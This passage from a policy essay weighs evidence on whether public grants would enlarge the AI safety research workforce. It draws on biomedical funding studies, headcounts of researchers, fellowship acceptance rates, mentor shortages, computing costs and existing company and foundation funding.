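After 2003 the budget stopped growing, and students who had enrolled in the good years graduated into a much worse job market. In what economists call a cobweb, people choose careers based on current jobs and wages, but training takes so long that conditions have changed by the time they qualify. Blume-Kohout and Clack found this pattern in biomedicine. A 1 per cent rise in the relative pay of biomedical scientists was associated with about 3.4 per cent more new students that year, but enrolment had no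 detectable connection with pay six years later, when those students would be looking for work.

From 2006 onwards, American universities generally produced more biomedical PhDs each year than there were new jobs in related fields. Relative pay for new PhDs fell, and they spent longer as postdocs. During the boom, universities had also hired more postdocs without creating permanent faculty posts to match. These extra postdocs were largely people with foreign doctorates, because the new American students were years from graduating. Even in an elite group of NIH fellows who began postdocs between 1992 and 1994, only 27 per cent held tenured or tenure-track posts eight years later, when the budget was still growing.

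*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* reports that after the doubling, the average time in the latest postdoc rose by about four months in biomedicine and fell by about two months in other fields, a difference-in-differences of about six months. Publications per person held roughly steady in biomedicine but declined elsewhere, which suggests that the biomedical postdocs were still productive. The average doesn't show whether people stayed because laboratories could finally afford to keep them or because they had no other jobs to go to.

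Supporters of public grants can reasonably blame the sudden stop for much of this. If the budget had grown half as fast for twice as long, students would have had more time to anticipate the change and universities would have had more time to create posts. Critics can reply that Congress sets budgets a year at a time and can't promise steady growth for the length of a doctorate.

### When the money stops

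Cuts are easier to study than increases because they often affect some researchers and not others. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) identifies 61 narrow fields in which federal funding fell by at least 40 per cent in a single year and later recovered. Such cuts often come from budget politics, for example when an agency has an unexpected shortfall, and have little to do with how promising the research is. The paper compares people who had depended on funding in these fields with people who depended on funding in 210 fields that never had a cut that large. The sample covered about 18,000 people at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017, including 1,300 in the fields that lost money.

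The cuts reduced a person's chance of working at a university by about 30 per cent, or about 15 percentage points from an average of 50 per cent. Most of the field budgets recovered within three years, but the affected researchers' own federal funding stayed about 28 per cent lower. People whose grants still had time to run were largely unharmed. Babina and colleagues also found that sudden increases in funding had effects in the opposite direction, though these estimates were less precise.

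Private money replaced part of what was lost. Where a field had any private funding, that funding rose by 29 per cent after a cut, and researchers' total funding fell by 14 per cent. Federal money made up about 80 per cent of the average researcher's funding, so a 28 per cent cut would by itself have reduced the total by about 22 per cent. Other sources replaced roughly a third of the loss, which left most of it uncovered. This evidence supports the Cato Institute's claim that some private money comes in when public money is cut.

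The researchers also published about 15 per cent fewer papers afterwards, and the decline was disproportionately in more basic and more cited papers. Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent in any given year roughly doubled, with the increase coming from faculty and graduate students, and companies owned more of the patents. The researchers were also much less likely to start or join a new high-tech firm, with the strongest effect among graduate students and postdocs. A switch from public to private funding may therefore change what students learn to produce and who owns their work, even if they stay in the same laboratory.

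Babina and colleagues studied people already on grants, so they could not count students whom departments never admitted. Their job data cover every department, but their publication data cover only biomedicine. At least one career result also depends on the method. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Color of Money*, a higher federal share of funding made researchers less likely to join an established company. The published version mentions no consistent effect of the cuts on such moves.

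Computer science had a cut on this scale in 2004, when the government reduced DARPA's budget for university computer science research by 43 per cent, from $214 million to $123 million. One reason it gave was that corporate funding of universities had risen. Opponents of new AI safety grants now make much the same argument. Babina and colleagues cite the cut as an example but do not estimate what happened to the people it affected.

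Laboratories can lose people even when their funding is only delayed. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied R01 grants that NIH renewed at the end of their term. In about a fifth of cases between 2005 and 2018, the new money started more than 30 days after the old money ended, and the median delay in these cases was 88 days. Delays sometimes occurred because Congress had not passed a budget in time or because the professor had to revise and resubmit the application. The researchers linked payroll records to tax records to compare people in laboratories that had a gap with people in laboratories that did not.

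| Group | Change in the chance of having no US job (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with one R01: everyone | +3.0 | 1.2 |
| Faculty | +0.3 | 1.5 |
| Postdocs and graduate students | +6.1 | 2.4 |
| Other staff and undergraduates | +2.6 | 1.5 |
| Born in the United States | +3.5 | 1.1 |
| Born abroad | +1.8 | 2.3 |
| Laboratories with several R01s: everyone | −0.9 | 0.9 |

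The figures, from Tham and colleagues, are averages over the five years after the grant expired. An effect needs to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By that test, the delays harmed trainees but had no detectable effect on faculty, though the effect on trainees could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.7 points. Professors with several R01s could move salaries from one grant to another, and their staff were not measurably harmed. The study included about 4,200 people in the 600 laboratories with a single R01, about 1,300 of them postdocs or graduate students.

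Few of the trainees seem to have gone on to something better. About 70 per cent of the increase in trainees without a US job came from people who had apparently left the country, and nearly all of it came from people who then published less. Among staff of all kinds who stayed in US jobs, those from laboratories whose funding was interrupted earned 20 per cent less than their peers.

Delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Professors told Tham and colleagues why even a brief gap can do damage. The university's union contract required one professor to warn staff six months in advance if their funding was not secure. Another lost a technician who had found a new job by the time the money came through.

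This suggests that keeping trained people may be cheaper than training new ones. The median laboratory with a single R01 spent $13,900 a month on wages, so covering an 88-day gap would cost about $40,000. The interrupted laboratories had 8.5 people on average, and each lost about a quarter of a person (0.03 × 8.5) to a delay. Bridging the gaps would therefore cost around $160,000 for each person who kept an American job, compared with $570,000 for a doctorate on the assumptions used earlier. The comparison is rough, because many people in these laboratories were technicians or undergraduates, and a funder could not know in advance which gaps would be short.

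Tham and colleagues found a smaller effect on how many people leave universities than Babina and colleagues did. Staff of the interrupted laboratories were at first 5 percentage points less likely to work at a university, but the gap closed after two years because staff were leaving the other laboratories too, so the delay had mostly made people leave sooner. Only trainees showed a clear loss over the whole five years, of about 5 points, compared with the 15 points that Babina and colleagues found for everyone. The most likely reason for the difference is that a late grant hurts one laboratory, whose best people can move to another nearby. When a whole field loses its money, the other laboratories aren't hiring either.

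The American grant terminations of 2025 and 2026 may be permanent, which makes them harsher in one respect than the funding losses in these two studies. Tham and colleagues looked only at grants that NIH eventually renewed, and Babina and colleagues looked only at fields whose budgets recovered. If the earlier results are a guide, students and postdocs in laboratories with a single grant will have suffered most, and many of those who left will not return when funding recovers.

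The effect on the number of new students is harder to predict. A department that doubts whether it can support someone for five or six years has good reason to admit fewer people, and those it turns away will not appear in payroll data. In computing, the federal government is the main source of support for about 4,600 of 20,604 doctoral students. As a hypothetical example, if a tenth of that support disappeared, universities would have to find other money for about 460 students or let their doctoral programmes shrink by just over 2 per cent. The loss would be larger in specialities that depend heavily on federal money.

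Enrolment figures alone cannot show how much of any decline the grant terminations caused. Stricter immigration rules could reduce enrolment in the same year, since most new computing PhDs hold temporary visas, and so could high salaries for people who skip graduate school. A convincing study would compare departments that lost many grants with similar departments that lost few. No such study seems to exist yet for computer science, and one of completed doctorates will take years, because a student who started in autumn 2025 would typically finish in 2031.

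### Would AI safety be any different?

Nobody appears to have published a causal study of AI safety grants, so the argument for them must rely on evidence from these other fields. Some of those results apply to AI safety better than others.

The finding that funded places bring in students should apply to AI safety, at least in part. It depends on universities turning away good applicants for lack of money, and Freeman and colleagues found such applicants across science and engineering. But NIH was expanding a field that already had thousands of laboratories. AI safety is much smaller, and if it is short of supervisors, the first grants may go to hiring postdocs trained elsewhere, much as biomedical laboratories hired from abroad. Recruiting them would relieve the shortage faster than training new PhDs, but the programme would not be training researchers.

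Students may respond less to a rise in stipends when the jobs they could take instead pay much more. For a student choosing between a $40,000 stipend and a $60,000 job, a 10 per cent rise in the stipend closes a fifth of the gap. If the job pays $200,000, as one at an AI company might, the same rise closes only a fortieth. People who still choose a doctorate presumably want something other than money, such as the freedom to pick their own problems, and a grant that offered more of that might attract them more cheaply than a slightly larger stipend.

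Funding gaps will probably push people out of universities in AI safety too, perhaps in larger numbers because they have better jobs to go to. Leaving should also hurt them less. The biomedical trainees in the study by Tham and colleagues often left the country and largely stopped publishing, whereas someone who can test AI models for dangerous behaviour may find a company job at several times the pay. Whether the field loses a researcher depends on the work the company assigns. Supporters who want more safety researchers of any kind may have little to regret, but the move is a loss for those who want researchers outside the companies.

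Tham and colleagues found no clear increase in joblessness among foreign-born people after funding delays, perhaps because universities can offer visas that private employers cannot. But nearly all of the foreign-born people who did leave American jobs because of the delays also left the country. Since many computing students are on temporary visas, a gap in AI safety funding could send much of the lost talent to other countries instead of to American companies.

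The results for postdoctoral fellowships are the hardest to apply to AI safety. An F32 raises the chance of winning an R01 because NIH awards R01s every year and a young scientist can plan a career around them. AI safety has had no grant program as dependable, so a fellowship can do little to help someone win a later grant. Students trained under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for example, can't apply for its grants as professors because NSF has archived the program. The lack of regular funding also makes it more likely that an AI safety laboratory will depend on a single grant, as the vulnerable biomedical laboratories did.

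Private funders may replace lost public money more readily in AI than they did in biomedicine, where industry paid for only 4.7 per cent of academic life sciences research in 2011. AI companies have far more reason to take an interest in university AI research. If they did replace it, a public funding cut would have less effect on the number of trainees, and the case that a new public grant adds trainees would also be weaker. But if private money again brings more patents and fewer open papers, students would still be learning to do research that outsiders find harder to use or check.

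The glut could also happen again. High salaries are drawing people towards AI, and students who start now will graduate in the early 2030s. A surplus of AI safety PhDs would do less harm than the biomedical one if companies still wanted their general skills, since people who can analyze a neural network can do many other jobs. Jobs in universities and nonprofits are more at risk because they depend on the same grants that pay for the training. If those grants stopped growing as the first large group of students finished, the field would have paid to train more people than it could employ.

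A direct test would need many more people than any one programme supports. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for example, might have supported about 24 students. Suppose researchers compared them with 24 students whose professors had narrowly missed a grant, and half of the second group stayed in AI safety. The share who stayed would have to differ by about 28 percentage points between the groups before the researchers could rule out chance at the usual confidence level. Detecting a difference of five points, about what the F32 achieved, would take at least 770 people in each group. Funders in several countries could reach that number by tracking their unsuccessful applicants as well as their successful ones and pooling the records.

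## Whether the field is short of money or of people

A 2025 count put the number of people working on technical AI safety at about 600. If that is right, a trial with 770 people in each group would need more than twice as many people as the field has. The evidence that this small field is short of researchers is mixed. One of its best-known organisations has money for staff it can't find, while a leading training programme turns away about 19 in 20 applicants. Whether public grants would help depends on which kinds of researchers are lacking and on how a shortage is defined.

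Employers who complain of a shortage usually mean that they can't fill posts at the pay they offer. Economists tend to be unsympathetic, because an employer who finds nobody at $100,000 might find several people at $150,000. A different complaint is that society has too few researchers, because much of the benefit of research goes to people who don't pay for it. Either kind of shortage can exist without the other.

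The number of unfilled jobs in a field is a poor measure of how much the public would gain from more people working in it. One of the research gaps Kraprayoon describes is how AI agents belonging to different firms might fail together. If no company will pay for this research, nobody will advertise a job in it, so there will be no vacancies even if the public would gain a lot from the work. High-speed trading firms, by contrast, may search for months for a mathematician who can make their trades slightly faster, though society would lose very little if they never found one.

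If society needs research that nobody will pay for, a grant can create the jobs, and suitable people may well be available to take them. But a grant for more jobs mostly increases competition for the same people when employers already have jobs they can't fill. Training could help those employers, but only if it produces the kind of people they are looking for.

### How many people work on AI safety

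The figure of 600 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. Its author listed 70 organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then guessed the size of each. The 67 still active had a total of 604 people. A separate list of organisations working on AI policy, governance and advocacy had about 500. In 2022 the same author had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

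Doubling in three years means growing by about 26 per cent a year. The author's fitted curve gives 21 per cent, but it assumes that every organisation has always been as large as it is today. For instance, the data count Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company was founded. This assumption overstates the field's past size and understates its growth.

The total for 2025 is probably too low. Readers who commented on the analysis were surprised at how few people it counted inside the big companies (40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI), and one thought Google DeepMind's team already had more than 40. Another noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, because the author keeps discovering people who were already in the field. If that pattern continues, the reader calculated, the true number would be 50 to 100 per cent higher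 than the current count, or somewhere between 900 and 1,200. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) covers only the AI companies and roughly estimates that their safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people at most.

The size of the field also depends on who counts as an AI safety researcher. About 130 of the 604 people listed work in some fifteen university groups. None of those groups is at the University of Virginia or Virginia Tech, although both won money under NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. An engineer who makes self-driving software safer would call that work AI safety, and so did NSF. The list mostly covers people who worry about general-purpose AI systems and belong to a community formed around that concern.

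Small programmes matter in a field of 600 people. Kraprayoon's proposed pilot might pay for 9 to 18 doctorates, which would enlarge the field by 1.5 to 3 per cent.

None of this establishes how many researchers there should be. One reader thought the number was very small compared with the number of people working on climate change. The author replied that it is hard to choose a fair comparison, since the Apollo programme took around 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone.

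### Unfilled jobs and rejected applicants

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models for dangerous abilities. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in an interview reported in August 2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts METR's staff at about 35 and the top salary in its job advertisements at $503,000. METR has since secured commitments of around $71 million, which would pay about 140 people the top salary for a year, four times its current staff.

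金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, includes more from Barnes's colleagues. Neev Parikh, a researcher, said the lack of people already limits which questions METR can study. Parikh would be delighted to see the field grow tenfold. Chris Painter, METR's president, said its pay is close to what the AI companies offer but doesn't include shares.

Company stock probably accounts for much of the difficulty. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes an OpenAI safety post that pays $295,000 to $445,000, so METR's best offer is higher in cash. But investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and an employee with some of its stock could end up much richer than one who moves to a nonprofit.

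METR could offer still more, but raising pay is expensive for an organisation that already has staff. If it paid one new researcher $50,000 a year above the usual rate and gave its 35 existing employees the same rise to avoid resentment, the increases would cost $1.8 million a year on top of the new researcher's normal salary. An employer in this position could reasonably leave the post empty even if it had plenty of money.

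So METR does have a shortage in the employer's sense. That doesn't establish a shortage across the field, because METR is one organisation and needs unusual people, who can judge the most advanced models and are willing to publish unwelcome findings about the companies that built them.

By contrast, far more beginners apply for training than are offered places. The best data come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks. MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* collects figures for other programmes, including SPAR, which is part-time, unpaid and online.

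| Programme | Applications | Places | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2025 | More than 2,000 | 32 | At most 1.6% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | – | More than 200 | About 20% |
| Other full-time, paid fellowships | – | – | 3–10% (estimate) |

These acceptance rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people all applied to the same five fellowships, each with 50 places, every fellowship would accept 5 per cent of its applicants. But a quarter of the people would get a place, as long as nobody took two.

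The rejections also don't show how many good researchers the field is losing. At MATS, 1,399 of the 2,203 applicants were eliminated before any mentor considered them, most because they fell below a cut-off on a score that a language model helped produce. MATS set the cut-off to leave mentors with a manageable number of applications. Some of the people below it may therefore have been capable, while others would never have succeeded as researchers.

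The waiting list is more informative. Mentors ranked 189 applicants, and 63 of them got no offer, although an experienced researcher had looked at each one and was at least willing to consider them. MATS (2026) gives its autumn fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and up to $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 each over ten weeks. At those rates, another 63 fellowships would cost just under $2 million, plus housing, meals, travel and staff. That is small by the standards of science funding, and it would have let MATS train 50% more people that summer if its mentors had had the time.

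### Are mentors the bottleneck?

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and concluded that the field has many talented beginners but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, even when there is money to pay them. Organisations therefore hold out for people who need almost no supervision.

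These were impressions from interviews, not measurements. But MATS's main work is training beginners, and a report that beginners are plentiful does not help promote that work, so there is some reason to believe it.

Job advertisements fit the same account. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) examined 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations in June 2026. Only 6 per cent were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had senior titles such as director or principal. The sample is small, and some of the senior posts, such as chief of staff, are not research jobs.

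A snapshot like this also exaggerates the skew towards senior posts, because hard-to-fill posts stay on the website longer. If an organisation hires one senior and one junior researcher every six months, and the senior search takes six months and the junior search one, then on an average day about six of every seven advertised posts will be senior, even though half the hires are junior. The snapshot is decent evidence that senior people are hard to find, but it is a poor guide to how many juniors get jobs.

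MATS's own numbers give less support to the idea that mentors set the limit. Its *Summer 2025* cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in *Summer 2026*. That is a 75 per cent increase in mentors but only a 22 per cent increase in fellows, which lowers the average from 1.7 fellows per mentor to 1.2. If mentors had been the only constraint, the number of fellows should have risen about as fast as the number of mentors.

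This may be because the new mentors have less time, want only one fellow each, or are pickier, or because MATS ran out of money or housing. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, twice as many as MATS used. Perhaps MATS thought that half of them would not do the job well. Either way, people willing to mentor are easier to find than the interviews suggest, and the shortage must be of people whom MATS or an employer trusts to do it.

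Trust also matters in hiring. The employers MATS interviewed gave most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a researcher they knew. They gave little weight to professors' references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some also found a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. So some of the field's apparent shortage of good people may reflect employers' difficulty in identifying them. A doctorate could provide much better evidence because a supervisor can watch someone work for five years, but a professor unknown to AI safety employers may struggle to convey that evidence to them.

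Beginners are the easiest group to add. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* records 878 applications for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, before duplicates were removed. MATS has gone from two cohorts a year to three. If all three are as large as the summer one, it will train about 360 people a year, while a technical field of 600 growing by 21 per cent a year would add only about 126 jobs. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since the field is probably larger than 600 and many fellows return to a degree. Still, the figures suggest that more people with ten weeks' experience are probably not the first thing the field needs from a government.

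Supervisors take much longer to train. If each of 100 supervisors has two doctoral students at a time, a doctorate takes five years, and a quarter of graduates go on to supervise, the first five years yield 50 new supervisors. That is growth of about 8 per cent a year, even if nobody retires. With four students each, it is about 15 per cent. The field has been growing faster than either rate, so the shortage would worsen if it relied on its own doctoral graduates for supervisors.

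80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, but adds that good managers need not be great researchers and may have been project managers or executive coaches. A manager who takes over planning and routine supervision leaves the senior researcher free to advise more people. Grants can pay for such managers within months. They can also buy a professor out of teaching for a term, or pay an established scientist in a neighbouring field to spend a year learning the subject. These grants would be quite different from the usual computer science grant.

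Private programmes have started to recruit more experienced people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new MATS Residency for researchers with their own long-term plans, who work largely independently for 6 to 24 months. It takes up to 30 people a year at salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. Two years at the top salary comes to $570,000, as much as an American doctorate costs on the assumptions used earlier. However, a resident needs little supervision and starts doing research at once.

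### When more money only raises pay

If the number of qualified people can't grow quickly, an increase in research funding may mostly raise their pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee made this case in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most spending on research and development goes on salaries, and a country can't produce many more scientists at short notice. Goolsbee found that increases in federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that ignore these pay rises may overstate the effectiveness of research policy by 30 to 50 per cent. The funding also crowds out private research, because companies that get no government money have to pay the higher salaries too and can afford less research.

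The effect of extra funding depends heavily on the supply of researchers. In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers each earn $200,000, so the payroll is $20 million. The government then adds $5 million a year for salaries.

| How supply responds | Pay | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody new is available | $250,000 | 100 |
| 1 per cent more pay brings about 0.5 per cent more people | $232,000 | 108 |
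| Any number of people will come at current pay | $200,000 | 125 |

In the middle case, most of the money goes to people who were already in the field. The government spends about $650,000 a year for each extra researcher, over three times what a researcher earned before.

Now suppose the government spends $5 million on doctorates instead. At $570,000 each, that pays for about nine. The salary money has to be spent again every year to keep eight extra researchers in the field, whereas nine new graduates may work in it for decades after a single payment. This is roughly why Paul Romer, in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000), thought American policy was mistaken. The government had subsidised companies' demand for scientists, for example through research tax credits, without considering whether universities would produce more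 of them. Romer proposed grants to encourage colleges to produce more science graduates, and fellowships that graduate students could take to the university of their choice.

Training also poses a problem in this example, because somebody must employ the graduates. If the payroll is still $20 million when they finish, 109 researchers will share it at about $183,000 each, and some will take better-paid jobs elsewhere. Something similar happened in biomedicine after its budget stopped growing. A government that wants a larger field needs to pay for training now and ensure there is money for jobs about six years later.

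An ordinary university grant adds to both the supply of researchers and the demand for them. Its students join the supply when they graduate, but its postdocs and research staff are hired from the existing supply. The tax credits for companies in the Federation of American Scientists' interpretability memo would subsidize demand, and Goolsbee's argument is a good reason to be wary of them in a field where METR can't fill posts at half a million dollars.

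Goolsbee, however, was writing about scientists and engineers across a whole economy. A country that wants more physicists mostly has to educate them, whereas AI safety can recruit from the rest of machine learning, which is many times its size. If machine-learning researchers will move for a modest pay rise or an interesting problem, the field is close to the bottom row of the table, and new money would buy a lot of research. If they won't, the field is closer to the top row, and the money would buy less.

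### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

The best evidence on such moves is again from biomedicine. Besides funding whatever scientists propose, NIH sometimes invites applications on a topic it chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. Even a move to a topic only slightly different from a scientist's earlier work required a substantial amount of expected funding.

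Funders still have reason to choose topics, because Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and that their extra output might more than make up for the cost of getting them to switch. But a funder can't assume that a new interpretability programme will bring in people from distant fields. Most applicants will already be close to the subject, and some will describe their existing work in new language.

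Changing research topics may be easier in machine learning than in biology. A biologist who takes up a new disease may need different animals, equipment and collaborators, while someone who goes from making language models faster to studying their internal workings keeps the same programming tools and much of the same mathematics. The *Roadmap* advises machine-learning researchers with several publications to skip the introductory courses and apply for the top fellowships, or directly for research jobs. For career changers more generally, it estimates that the move takes several months if things go well, and typically a year or more.

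Experience can make it harder to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' work in technology, law, consulting and other fields, who called the move the most complicated career change they had made. Their difficulty may not be typical, because few of them were likely to be machine-learning researchers and people who find a move easy have less reason to talk about it. But experienced people who change fields give up a reputation and a circle of colleagues as well as a salary, and a grant replaces only the salary.

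Doctoral students have much less to give up than professors. A student who hasn't yet chosen a subject can begin in AI safety for the same stipend as in any other part of computing, so the switching cost that Myers found hardly arises. The finding therefore suggests that grants for students are cheap compared with grants that try to redirect professors, and it isn't an argument against all public grants. But students need supervisors, and if the field has too few, someone will still have to persuade professors to change topic.

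People may also stay at the companies for reasons other than money. Painter suggested that more of their employees might join METR, even without equity, if there were clear rules about outside testing of AI models, and that the field could then grow very quickly, though Barnes also wants a larger share of AI investment to go to safety and governance, according to 金融界's report of the interview. If Painter is right, a law requiring independent audits might bring in experienced people faster than any grant programme, because they could be sure the work had a future.

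### Computing power

A well-supervised student with a stipend may still lack the computing power to do the research. *The case for federally funded AI research*, an opinion piece in The Hill by Dean Ball, then at the Hoover Institution, argues that limited access to GPUs, the chips on which most AI research runs, is what holds academics back. Ball wants publicly funded research on interpretability and safety, but thinks that giving academics more money without more chips will only make the problem worse.

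This is Goolsbee's argument applied to hardware. When chips are scarce, a professor with a new grant can rent some only by outbidding another professor. Ball was writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, but chips were still scarce long afterwards. In November 2025 Nvidia, the main supplier, said that cloud companies had sold out of computing capacity. A manufacturer can expand in less time than it takes to finish a doctorate, so over several years more funding should relieve a shortage of chips more easily than a shortage of supervisors.

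Government funding won't fully solve researchers' lack of access to the most advanced AI capabilities. Ellen Zegura, who was running NSF's computing directorate, admitted in January 2026 that NSF will be "priced out of" some capabilities at the very top. According to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, NSF is aiming for broad access one level down. Zegura considers that useful as long as researchers stay within "shooting distance" of the top. Otherwise, someone with a promising idea has no way to get from a first test to a full-scale one. The National AI Research Resource is supposed to provide some of that access.

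How much computing a researcher needs depends on the project. A theorist may need very little, and 687 of MATS's 2,203 applicants chose theory as one of their interests. But the *Roadmap* estimates that more than 80 per cent of full-time AI safety researchers do experimental work, which can be expensive. MATS's computing allowance for the autumn is $8,000 a month, more than its stipend.

Over a full year the same allowance would be $96,000, nearly as much as the $100,000 assumed earlier for a doctoral student's stipend, tuition and overhead. If the students' half of the $10.9 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems also had to cover this allowance, it would pay for about five doctorates instead of nearly ten. Few students would spend the maximum every month for five years, and many experiments on small, freely downloadable models cost far less. Even so, such costs are a good reason for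 Kraprayoon's plan to give scholars computing resources as well as a stipend.

Some research requires access to models that even a generous computing budget cannot buy. METR studies models that frontier AI companies have not yet released, and it accepts computing from those companies but not money. A student who wants to test an unreleased model needs the company's permission.

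## What companies and foundations already pay for

A student who needs a company's permission to study its unreleased model may learn best by working there. The company has the model, the computers to run it and colleagues who already study it. It also has a commercial reason to train people, because a product that harms its users can lead to lawsuits. Critics of public grants therefore have a stronger case than the claim that the field has private money. They can argue that companies will train people for the safety work their products need, that foundations will fund research that earns nothing, and that both can move faster than a government. A new public programme would then mostly support people who would have been funded anyway.

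### What companies pay for

Salaries are probably the companies' largest contribution. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 85 safety researchers between them in the 2025 headcount, a figure that is almost certainly too low by now. At $370,000 each, the middle of the range OpenAI advertised for a safety post, those 85 would cost about $31 million a year, excluding shares and computing. NSF's awards for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems totaled $10.9 million over up to four years. Junior researchers on company teams also learn much as doctoral students do, by working beside experienced researchers.

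Companies can close their safety teams whenever they like. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, Ronan Farrow reported in *The New Yorker* that OpenAI had dissolved two of them, including its superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people. Hours after his report, in April 2026, OpenAI announced a fellowship for outside researchers.

That fellowship lasts just under five months. OpenAI (2026) provides a stipend, computing and mentors, and expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. Fellows learn from OpenAI's researchers but don't get access to its internal systems, so they can't study its unreleased models from the inside. Part of the advantage that critics see in company training is therefore open only to employees.

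Anthropic's Fellows Program lasts four months, and the next cohort starts in January 2027. Applicants need strong programming skills but no doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Two of the program's five tracks cover safety and security. Another two, on reinforcement learning and on the performance of machine-learning systems, sound closer to ordinary AI development. Anthropic reports that over 40 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time job offer. If the 32 fellows of autumn 2025 received offers at the same rate, the company made at least 13.

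A fellowship like this largely avoids the problem of an employer paying for general training and then losing the trainee to a competitor. Anthropic can watch 32 people work for four months and hire the ones it likes, and on the others it loses a few months' stipend, computing and mentors' time. A company that sponsors a doctorate must wait more than five years to find out whether it gets anything back. This suggests that companies will pay more readily for short training than for long training. The enrolment figures fit this, since companies, foundations, state governments and foreign sources together are the main supporters of only about 6 per cent of American doctoral students in computing.

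Mace AI's fellowship at the University of Virginia is one of the exceptions. The company tests other firms' AI agents by attacking them as a hacker would, so better ways of understanding agents would improve what it sells. Greg Frank, its chief scientist, said that a good university generates ideas the company could not come up with alone, according to the UVA School of Data Science. Mace AI wants researchers to study, among other questions, how to measure harm that several agents cause together. This falls within one of the three areas in which Kraprayoon expects the market to underinvest, so there is at least some private investment there, but Mace AI has promised money for only one student and one year.

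Companies also give money to outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several foundations in October 2023. The fund has raised just over $10 million, according to *AI Safety Fund*, a page by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs it. In December 2025 it announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Only four went to universities, and the rest went to nonprofits and companies, which may train junior staff but don't award doctorates. The fund's original manager, the Meridian Institute, has closed, and the Forum will spend the remaining money on narrow projects.

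Four of the richest companies in AI, with help from foundations, have put together a $10 million fund, which is about the size of NSF's awards under one small programme. If all of it went to doctoral students, it would pay for about 17 doctorates. This is weak evidence that companies will support universities on the scale the field needs.

### What foundations pay for

Foundation funding is much stronger evidence for the critics. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it put $5 million into NSF's programme, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million,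 enough to pay for Kraprayoon's $40 million-a-year fellowship programme for almost nine years.

Some of this money will be spent over several years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years. Even so, $1 billion is nearly a third of what the federal government invested in all non-defence AI research in 2025.

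*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* collects figures for the field's main private funders. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
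| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Five smaller funders | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

The table covers policy work and advocacy as well as research. For technical safety research alone, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The Longview figure for 2026 is an estimate that doubles the amount Longview directed in the first half of the year. Still, the total would have to be many times too high for the field to be poorly funded.

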